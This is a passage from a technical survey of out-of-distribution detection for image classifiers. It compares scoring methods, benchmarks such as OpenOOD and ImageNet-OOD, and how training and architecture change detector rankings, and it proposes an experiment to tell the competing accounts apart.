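Suppose 10% of the recorded inputs are OOD and an input near 2 is 1.3 times as common in deployment as in training. Then g = (1.3 − 0.9)/0.1 = 4, the value for the narrow source at x = 2.

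POSCOD also estimates π′, assuming that the OOD distribution isn't partly a copy of the ID distribution. Even when this assumption holds, a change in class proportions can make its estimate wrong. If 10% of the recorded inputs belong to class C, values typical of A become 0.9 times as common as before and values typical of B become 1.1 times as common. The same changes occur if no new class appears but the share of B rises from 50% to 55%. With the costs in the example, the system would stop using the label B in either case.

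Franc and colleagues report that POSCOD outperformed existing detectors in their ImageNet tests. In the main comparison, half of the unlabelled sample was OOD, and those images came from the same collection as the test images, so POSCOD had considerably more information than a detector trained on ID data alone.

An easier approach is to replace r(x) and g(x) with two existing scores. Franc and colleagues call this a double-score method and, for example, combine MSP with a nearest-neighbour score. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) likewise offers one estimator that combines existing scores using only ID data and another that also uses a sample of OOD data.

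The theorem does not guarantee that such substitutes will work, because a distance in feature space need not be a likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues normalised the Mahalanobis score and MSP, then added them together. This improved results on textures for some networks but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere. A weighted sum is optimal only for the exact r(x) and g(x). In the 2024 tests, a non-linear combination called SIRC sometimes did better than a weighted sum when both used popular OOD scores.

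### One probability for "unknown"

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) starts from a similar criticism. Many systems reject an input as certainly OOD if its unfamiliarity score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise classify it as if it were certainly ID. They therefore reject an unfamiliar input even when it is easy to classify, but accept a doubtful label if the input looks slightly more familiar.

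Their method adds an "unknown" class to the softmax layer in three steps:

1. Compute the unfamiliarity score for a set of labelled ID inputs that the classifier hasn't used in training.
2. Relabel the 5% with the highest scores as "unknown".
3. Learn a function that converts the unfamiliarity score into a logit for "unknown", so that the extended softmax predicts the revised labels well.

Suppose this logit is 3 for a picture. If the logits for "cow" and "camel" are 5 and 0, the picture gets an 88% probability of being a cow and 12% of being unknown. If they are 1 and 0, the probability of "unknown" rises to 84%. So a picture with a clear label has to be more unfamiliar before the system flags it.

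The rule from the cost-based model has the same property only until the OOD term alone exceeds the rejection cost. After that, it rejects the input regardless of confidence in the label. In the extended softmax, by contrast, a large enough class logit can always outweigh the logit for "unknown". This matters at x = 10, where the class logits are large and the learned function has to extrapolate because it was fitted only to ID inputs. The 5% of relabelled inputs are also ID, so the method calibrates the probability of "unknown" to a share the designer chose, which may be quite different from the true base rate of OOD inputs.

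### What counts as outside for a pretrained model

All of these rules require an ID distribution, but for a model trained on much of the web it isn't obvious which one to use. For CLIP, which links images to text, "ID" could mean the pretraining data, the labelled images used to adapt the model to a task, or whatever fits the class names the user supplies. Lu and colleagues treat large pretrained models separately, partly because the definition of OOD is changing for them. They group the methods by whether they receive no examples of the ID classes, a few, or a full training set.

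The pretraining data are a poor standard for deciding what counts as OOD for most users. If OOD meant "absent from pretraining", a photograph of an aeroplane would hardly ever count, so someone using CLIP to sort cats from dogs would get no warning about it. The definition that Miyai and colleagues report for CLIP avoids this problem because it is based on the user's list of classes.

Under this definition, a user can change an input from OOD to ID by typing a new class name, without changing the network. Suppose a picture of an aeroplane has a similarity of 0.21 to the caption for "cat" and 0.18 to the caption for "dog", and the model multiplies these similarities by 100 before applying softmax. The model then gives "cat" a probability of 95%. Adding the class "aeroplane" makes the picture ID, and if the similarity to that caption is 0.30, the new class gets a probability of more than 99.9%.

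In the cost-based model, the distribution p_ID must describe the inputs that belong to the user's task, because the costs and the base rate refer to that task. The network's earlier training still affects how well it detects other inputs. In Li and colleagues' comparison of networks, earlier exposure to the supposedly new classes probably helped, so the result provides little evidence about how well networks detect objects that are also new to the encoder.

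Adapting the encoder can also reduce this advantage, as fine-tuning did with DINOv2 in the single-domain experiments. Two systems built on the same encoder and the same classes may therefore be able to detect different outside inputs.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead use CLIP to measure how far a collection of images is from the ID dataset. They compute four distances in CLIP's feature space, three based on images alone and one that compares images with the names of the ID classes, and use them to sort OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups. The SVHN house numbers are in the mid group for the CIFAR datasets but the far group for TinyImageNet, so how foreign the same images are can depend on the task. The image-based distances ranked the datasets in largely the same order across three versions of CLIP, but the distance based on class names varied between versions, which may also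 be a problem for systems that define what is ID by class names alone.

Failure detection depends least on these definitions, because whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on what the encoder saw in pretraining. Pretrained models also offer an alternative to rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Lu and colleagues distinguish OOD detection, which flags unfamiliar categories, from zero-shot learning, which tries to name categories that had no training examples. A CLIP user can turn the first task into the second by adding the category's name to the list of labels, but only for categories someone has thought of in advance.

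## What experiments show about the competing views

Researchers usually judge detectors on a benchmark, a fixed collection of ID and OOD inputs. Which score performs best changes with the OOD images, the type of network and the training method. If one account of OOD uncertainty were right and the others wrong, its scores should perform best on most benchmarks.

### Building a benchmark

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, standardised the comparison of nearly 40 methods. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, their procedure has five steps:

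1. Train the classifier on the 50,000 training images. Use 9,000 of the test images as ID inputs and set aside the other 1,000 for adjusting the detectors.
2. Choose OOD collections with different classes, and remove any images that show a known class. This step removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.
3. Divide the collections into near and far OOD. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are near because they also show specific objects. Digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far.
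4. Adjust each detector on the 1,000 ID images set aside earlier and on images from 20 TinyImageNet classes that don't appear in the test.
5. Compute the scores, then the AUROC and FPR@95 for each OOD collection.

The second step makes the benchmark a test of new-class detection. Images of known classes in unfamiliar styles are either left out or, in what Zhang, Yang and colleagues call the full-spectrum version, counted as ID. A perfect source detector would flag those images and be marked wrong. All the current methods they tested performed much worse on the full-spectrum version.

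Their formal definition of OOD also refers to labels. A distribution is OOD if almost all its probability lies in a region of inputs and labels to which the ID source assigns almost none. Class C in the numerical example is OOD under this definition because its label never occurs in training, even though no score computed from x can detect it.

The third step works differently for ImageNet-1K. Its thousand classes are so varied that Zhang, Yang and colleagues couldn't separate near OOD from far OOD by meaning, so they grouped the OOD collections by how well existing detectors performed on them. Scores on near OOD are therefore lower partly because of how the groups were defined.

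Which score performs best can depend on the choice of OOD inputs, even when every score is exact. The table below gives the AUROC of two scores on the numerical example, treated as a small benchmark with three normal distributions as OOD sources.

| OOD source | Label uncertainty | Low density |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
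| Mean 10, standard deviation 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

On a benchmark with the sources around 0 and 2, label uncertainty does better than density, with an average of 0.72 against 0.58. If the designer replaces the source around 2 with the one around 10, density does better, with 0.93 against 0.47.

### Tuning on the test outliers

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as how strongly to alter the input. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that several earlier papers, such as those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, chose these settings using the test samples, including OOD ones. The results for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where the full Mahalanobis method accepted only 3.6% of OOD images, may therefore be too optimistic.

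This kind of tuning gives a detector information about the foreign source that it shouldn't need if its account is correct. Li and colleagues' shifted density model had a similar advantage.

Outlier exposure raises a similar problem. In the first version of OpenOOD, the OOD training images shared some classes with the OOD test images, so a network could learn to recognise those classes directly, which is ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 keeps the two sets of classes separate.

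### New classes without a change of style

Even with separate tuning data, an OOD collection may contain known classes or differ from the ID images in style. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reports both problems in popular tests for ImageNet-1K classifiers. One OOD collection included "pastry dough", although "dough" is a known class, and another included "basin", whose pictures are often indistinguishable from those of the known class "lakeside". Collections from outside ImageNet avoid some of these overlaps, but their images come from different sources and were selected differently, so a detector might respond to those differences instead of the new class.

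ImageNet-OOD, the collection that Li and colleagues also used, is their remedy. They started with ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes, so that the photographs on both sides have the same origin. They then narrowed down the classes:

- They removed the thousand known classes along with every broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes the known class "ice cream".
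- They removed all organisms, since the category tree is unreliable there. It doesn't record, for example, that cattle are herbivores.
- They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as variants of known ones. A network that separates dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat is OOD.
- They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and another six removing mislabelled images.

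The result has 31,807 images from 637 classes. It can't show how well detectors recognise unfamiliar animals, because it contains none.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows the average AUROC for six of the detectors. OpenImage-O is a hand-checked OOD collection from outside ImageNet. In the last column, the ID inputs come from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes, and the OOD inputs come from ImageNet-OOD.

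| Score | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| MaxLogit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 |

On OpenImage-O, three of the newer scores beat MSP by 3 to 4 percentage points. On ImageNet-OOD their advantage almost disappears, and the best of the nine detectors beats MSP by less than one point. This suggests that much of the apparent progress came from detecting differences in the source of the images. But the new classes in the two collections also differ, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of image source.

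Every score in the last column is below 0.5, so the detectors usually rate a drawing of a known object as more likely to be out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP makes this mistake least often. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich barely affected the classifier, which still labeled it "ostrich" with 98% confidence. But the ViM score ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD before the zoom and 62% after it.

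Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also ran detectors on five networks with random weights. They argue that a sound detector should perform at chance on these networks, which have learned nothing about any class. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred photographs and rated noisy ones as unusually familiar. This is a fair objection to using the scores for new-class detection. It is less convincing against source detection, because blur changes the image whether or not a network has learned to classify it, and a distance score can still compare blurred pictures with stored training examples.

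### One score, two verdicts

Whether sensitivity to style is a fault depends on the aim of the test. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the renditions in ImageNet-R as inputs that a detector should flag, because a classifier may be less accurate on them. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC for separating them from ordinary photographs was 0.805 for MSP and 0.870 for energy. Energy does better than MSP here because it is more sensitive to style, which is also why it did worse when the renditions counted as ID.

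The results also depend on what happens to ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured this on 56 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, comparing MSP, the nearest-neighbour score and GRAM, which checks for unusual statistics in the features of several layers.

| AUROC for separating | MSP | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
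| Correctly from wrongly labelled ID images | 0.848 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| Correctly labelled ID images from OOD | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Wrongly labelled ID images from OOD | 0.677 | 0.840 | 0.897 |

These figures are some of the clearest evidence that the scores measure different things. GRAM responds only to an image's source, whether or not the label is right. MSP responds strongly to classification mistakes and often flags misclassified ID images as OOD. MSP is therefore better for avoiding wrong labels on ID images, and GRAM is better for detecting OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues count GRAM's insensitivity to mistakes as robustness, but it would be a serious weakness in failure detection.

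An ordinary benchmark combines the last two rows into one number. If the classifier labels a share a of the ID images correctly, then

AUROC = a · AUROC for correctly labelled images + (1 − a) · AUROC for wrongly labelled images

For MSP with an accuracy of 76%, this gives 0.852. If accuracy rose to 86% and both parts stayed the same, MSP's result would rise to 0.875, while GRAM's would not improve. MSP would seem better at detecting OOD inputs, although it would separate neither group from them any better than before.

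The ranking can also change because scores rate misclassified images differently. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that MaxLogit and MSP rank ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. MaxLogit's small advantage in new-class detection came from rating misclassified ID images as more familiar. When the task was to flag every wrong prediction, MSP led MaxLogit by 0.869 to 0.841, and it had the highest AUROC in all five of their failure-detection tests.

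Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with outlier-aware accuracy, a measure that also counts labels. An ID prediction counts as correct only if the label is right, and a flag counts only if it catches an OOD image that the classifier got wrong. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the average over all thresholds was 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for MaxLogit and 0.655 for energy. The differences are small, but the scores rank in the reverse order on the covariate-shift tests.

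### Outlier exposure on larger benchmarks

Wang and colleagues compared methods from OOD detection and open-set recognition on each other's tests. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 for six OOD collections and other networks on subsets of classes for four open-set tasks. Methods that did well in one field tended to do well in the other. With MSP as the score, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 0.934 to 0.986 on the OOD collections and from 0.889 to 0.932 on the open-set tasks, but AUROC fell slightly on TinyImageNet, from 0.798 to 0.787.

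The advantage did not hold on larger problems. The next table gives results for MaxLogit with a ResNet-50 and outliers from two sources, Places (a collection of scenes) and YFCC-15M (a large collection of varied web photographs). The bird test uses species that closely resemble the known ones.

| Training | Renditions in ImageNet-R | Difficult new ImageNet classes | Difficult new bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
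| Ordinary | 0.867 | 0.751 | 0.793 |
| Outlier exposure with Places | 0.805 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Outlier exposure with YFCC-15M | 0.820 | 0.726 | 0.703 |

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by measuring how close the training outliers are to the OOD test images in feature space. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the nearest neighbours of an OOD image were usually among the outliers. On the larger benchmarks they often weren't, and AUROC fell as the distance grew. Replacing the outliers on the CIFAR-10 benchmark with YFCC-15M also made the results worse, further evidence that the match between outliers and test images matters.

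The likelihood-ratio account predicts this result when the stated alternative is wrong. The result also limits what can be concluded from the success of Hendrycks and colleagues with unrelated outliers. Some differences between training and test outliers do little harm, but a large and varied collection of training outliers can still be a poor substitute for the inputs that will appear in use.

### The effect of training

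Most detectors are first tested on a network trained with a standard recipe, but the recipe matters as much as the detector's score. In 2022, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* reported that GradNorm, a score based on gradients, beat ViM on a network trained with added noise but lost to it on a network trained with automatically chosen image alterations.

Wang and colleagues give a clear example with Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and matching blends of their labels. The AUROC is the average over six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10.

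| Score | Ordinary training | With Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.934 | 0.878 |
| MaxLogit | 0.944 | 0.866 |
| Energy | 0.945 | 0.835 |

Mixup reversed the order of the scores. It also raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8% but made detection much worse. One likely reason is that training on blended labels shrinks the largest logits for ordinary images, and energy and MaxLogit depend on the size of those logits.

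Krumpl and colleagues ran a larger study with 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on the same ImageNet images, so differences in architecture or data could not explain the results. They applied 21 detectors to eight OOD test sets and divided the variation in AUROC among its causes. The kind of OOD images (near, far, very different or synthetic) explained 34%. The combination of detector and training recipe explained another 21%, far more than either did by itself. Without the near-OOD images, on which all the detectors struggled, the combination's share rose to 33%.

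SCALE, which rescales the features before computing energy, had the best average rank. But SCALE and ReAct, which cuts off unusually large feature values, did best or nearly best with the original training recipe, and their results varied widely with others. Their rules rely on patterns that newer training methods alter. GRAM's average AUROC was only 1.7 percentage points lower than with the original recipe.

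The study also complicates Vaze and colleagues' finding that accurate classifiers are better at detecting unknown classes. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the original recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, and −0.08 for those at or above it. The lower range consists mainly of networks trained to resist deliberately altered images, so the rise may be partly due to that training. The decline in the upper range is slight on average, but it shows that a more accurate network needn't be a better detector. The same rise and fall appeared separately for correctly and wrongly labelled ID images.

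### Convolutional networks and transformers

The choice of architecture can also reverse the ranking. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared 16 existing scores with their own on three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. Because they were promoting their own method, the comparison among the existing scores is more useful here than the margin by which theirs won. The table gives the average AUROC of ImageNet-1K classifiers over eight OOD datasets.

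| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Energy | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| ASH | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis after dividing features by their length | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of training images | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| Nearest neighbours, all training images | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.859 |
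| CORE | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

ASH sets the smaller features to zero and recomputes the logits from the rest. This works on a ResNet, where many features are already close to zero, but removes useful information from a transformer.

The main comparison gave the detectors only about 13 training images per class. With all the training images, the nearest-neighbour AUROC on ViT rises from 0.448 to 0.778, close to that of MSP, so the low figure reflects a lack of stored examples more than a failure of the distance account. Dividing features by their length likewise raised the Mahalanobis score on ResNet-50 from 0.636 to 0.825. Two versions of the same account can therefore differ more in performance than two different accounts do.

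The architecture also affects where distance-based scores do well. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the normalised Mahalanobis score was worse than the energy score at detecting CIFAR-10 images (0.716 against 0.792) but better at detecting house numbers (0.897 against 0.835). On Swin, it beat the energy score on all eight OOD datasets, both near and far.

CORE combines the two approaches. It splits the feature vector into a part parallel to the predicted class's weights and a remainder perpendicular to them. If the features are (3, 4) and the weights are (1, 0), the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4), and only the first affects the logit for the predicted class. An input with features (3, −4) has the same logit but an opposite remainder. If the remainders of that class's training images usually point in the direction (0, 1), the second input looks out-of-distribution.

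The method adds the energy-based confidence to a measure of how well the remainder matches its class, after putting both on a common scale. Across all five networks, confidence alone averaged 0.806, the remainder alone 0.813 and the sum 0.849. This is good evidence that the features contain information missing from the logits. The sum does not always flag an input when only one part is unusual, although Yang, Kim and Bahk describe it that way. An input three standard deviations above average on confidence and two below on the remainder still gets a positive total, so it looks more familiar than a typical ID image.

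Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier investigated why the best-performing score changes. They compared 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a fine-tuned transformer, using four ID datasets and OOD collections at three distances. They then used statistical tests to find the group of scores that couldn't be distinguished from the best.

| Task | VGG-13 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on ID images | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
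| Near OOD | Mainly energy and MaxLogit | No dominant family |
| Mid and far OOD | Mainly scores based on feature geometry | Mainly scores based on what a low-dimensional summary of the features leaves out |

They then measured how tightly each class's features cluster around their mean and how closely these means align with the classifier's weights. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

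A model trained on the VGG-13 results used these measurements to choose a shortlist of about eight scores for a new ResNet-18, without OOD examples. The average gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. A shortlist has an advantage over a single score because the evaluation picks its best member, but the predicted shortlist also did better than random shortlists of the same size. For 47 ImageNet networks and for fine-tuned transformers, however, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones.

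### Why AUROC can't settle the dispute

Three results recur in these studies despite their different designs. Softmax-based scores are the best at finding mislabelled ID images, no score is best on every dataset and network, and scores that depend on large logits or sparse features lose much of their advantage when training or architecture changes those patterns. The first result supports Chow's account for its original purpose, but none of the three shows that one account of OOD uncertainty is correct in general.

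A high AUROC is weak evidence for an account because very different quantities can rank inputs in the same order. If all the OOD inputs in the numerical example are near 10, density, Mahalanobis distance and the variance of the Gaussian process all have an AUROC of almost exactly 1. So does the raw value of x, which isn't a measure of uncertainty.

The order is also weak evidence that the probabilities are right. With a base rate of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 4 gives a 3.9% probability that the input is OOD. A detector that reports the square of every ratio would give this input a probability of 14% but have the same AUROC. Testing the account would require checking whether about 3.9% of inputs with a ratio of 4 are OOD.

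A low AUROC is also ambiguous. The account may be based on the wrong quantity for the task, or the detector may just estimate that quantity badly, as the nearest-neighbour score did with too few images.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

A more informative experiment would vary one factor at a time and check whether each score changes as its account predicts. Computer-generated pictures of dogs would work, because the experimenter can control how often each breed, pose and background appears.

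| Change | Expected effect | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Make a rare breed ten times as common, with the same total number of pictures | Its density rises | Label uncertainty for pictures that clearly show the breed |
| Generate ten times as many pictures in the same proportions | Epistemic uncertainty falls | The true density and label uncertainty |
| Merge all the breeds into one class, "dog" | An unfamiliar breed no longer counts as a new class, and doubt between two breeds disappears | The density of the pictures |
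| Train the network to name the background as well as the breed | Feature distance becomes more sensitive to strange backgrounds | The density of the pixels |
| Replace the stated outliers | The likelihood ratio changes | Every score that doesn't use outliers |

If a breed becomes ten times as common but the distribution of its pictures stays the same, a score equal to −log p(x) should fall by about 2.3 for pictures that only that breed could produce. A score that merely ranks familiar pictures above strange ones might not change by this amount, even if its AUROC is excellent.

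For the statistical test, the prediction is about false alarms rather than the score. After each change, the experimenter would draw a new calibration set from the altered source and check that the test, at α = 5%, still flags no more than about 5% of new ID pictures. This should hold for all the scores, including those that fail every other check in the table.
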